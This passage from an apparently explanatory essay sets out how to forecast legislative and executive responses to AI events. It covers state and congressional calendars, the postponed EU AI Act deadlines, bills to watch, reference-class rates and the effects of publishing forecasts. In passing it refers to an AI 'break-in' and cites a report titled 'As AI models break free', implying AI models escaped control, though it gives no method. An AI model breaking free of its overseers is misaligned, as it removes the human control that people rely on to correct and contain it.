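State legislatures also follow fixed calendars. A release in March would reach the Texas and Illinois legislatures in mid-session, while one in June would miss both. California has become the state to watch for AI laws, but Gavin Newsom leaves the governor's office on 4 January 2027, so his record of signing and vetoing bills is little guide to what his successor will do. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to continue even if Congress adopts a federal standard.

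Scheduled dates can move. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but European legislators postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement mostly gave Brussels more time. Most of the standards are still unfinished, so a forecaster should not treat the new date as certain.

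### Signs worth watching

An existing draft is a better guide to the response than a new bill written after the event. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed their AI framework on 4 June 2026, more than six weeks before OpenAI confirmed the break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A colleague therefore had a text to add containment rules to. The bill still got no vote in the House, so a good draft raises the odds of a law without making one likely.

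*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October on another bill to follow, which would have the secretary of defence set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Because it deals with the Pentagon, it would fit naturally into the defence bill, and its appearance in a committee text in June 2027 would be a strong sign. The forecaster should decide beforehand whether a duty that falls only on military contractors counts as a rule on advanced AI.

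Claims by committees are harder to interpret. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is seeking to chair the House Science Committee and has promised "responsible regulations for AI", according to Reuters. In 2026 members of the Senate's commerce, homeland security and intelligence committees each promoted their own AI proposals, which produced a hearing and no law. Competing claims therefore make hearings more likely but may delay a statute. A scheduled markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, is much better evidence than such claims.

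Forecasters should also watch related issues that could affect AI rules. As of late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Chuck Schumer has since named those costs as a priority for 2027, and senators could attach safety rules to a bill on data centres.

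A demand from the Commission for access to the model itself would be a sign that an EU decision is coming. Further letters asking for information would only show that the Commission remains at the lowest level of escalation.

### The case against such forecasts

The 75 percent rate for executive action comes from only six demonstrations. Even if they were independent, and all rates had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the true rate could lie anywhere from 42 to 96 percent with 95 percent probability. They are not independent, since the same White House responded to Mythos and to the break-in within six months. Merging those two into one case lowers the estimate only slightly, to (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71 percent, so dependence is mainly a reason to state a wider range. Most of the range in this example comes from the choice of reference class. The same ratios applied to a starting point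 of 33 percent give 27 percent for an executive action instead of 53.

The pattern may also have changed in 2026, which would make older cases misleading. The executive branch issued an order much sooner after Mythos than after ChatGPT. Forecasters can account for this by weighting recent cases more heavily. Counting both 2026 events twice modestly raises the chance of a timely executive action, from 60 to 69 percent before adjustment. The November elections may have altered the pattern again, though. The case for reweighting the statute forecast is weaker, because Congress passed no AI safety law in 2026 even though the year was much more alarming than earlier ones.

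The most serious objection is that a handful of officials decide the response. Trump called off a signing ceremony a few hours before it was due, and Ted Cruz stopped a bill by himself. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" after the break-in. No average of past events can predict one person's change of mind, but a forecaster can still account for it. Suppose there is an even chance that advisers who favour action prevail, and that an executive action follows 80 percent of the time if they do and 26 percent of the time if they do not. The average is 53 percent, and the forecaster can move it towards 80 or 26 percent on news of which side is winning. A statute needs hundreds of votes, so individual whims matter less to its chances, though one person can still block it. Forecasts of executive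 action should therefore usually stay further from 0 and 100 percent than forecasts of statutes.

Finally, people may act on a forecast and change the outcome. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, and such a fall gives companies a reason to lobby and politicians a reason to hesitate. A developer that expected a restriction might delay its release or offer officials early access, making the restriction unnecessary. One small forecast among many is unlikely to have such effects, but an influential forecaster can limit them by recording the probability privately and publishing it after the deadline. The forecaster could also publish two forecasts, one for a release with early government access and one for a release without it. The developer could then choose either kind of release without making either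 forecast wrong.
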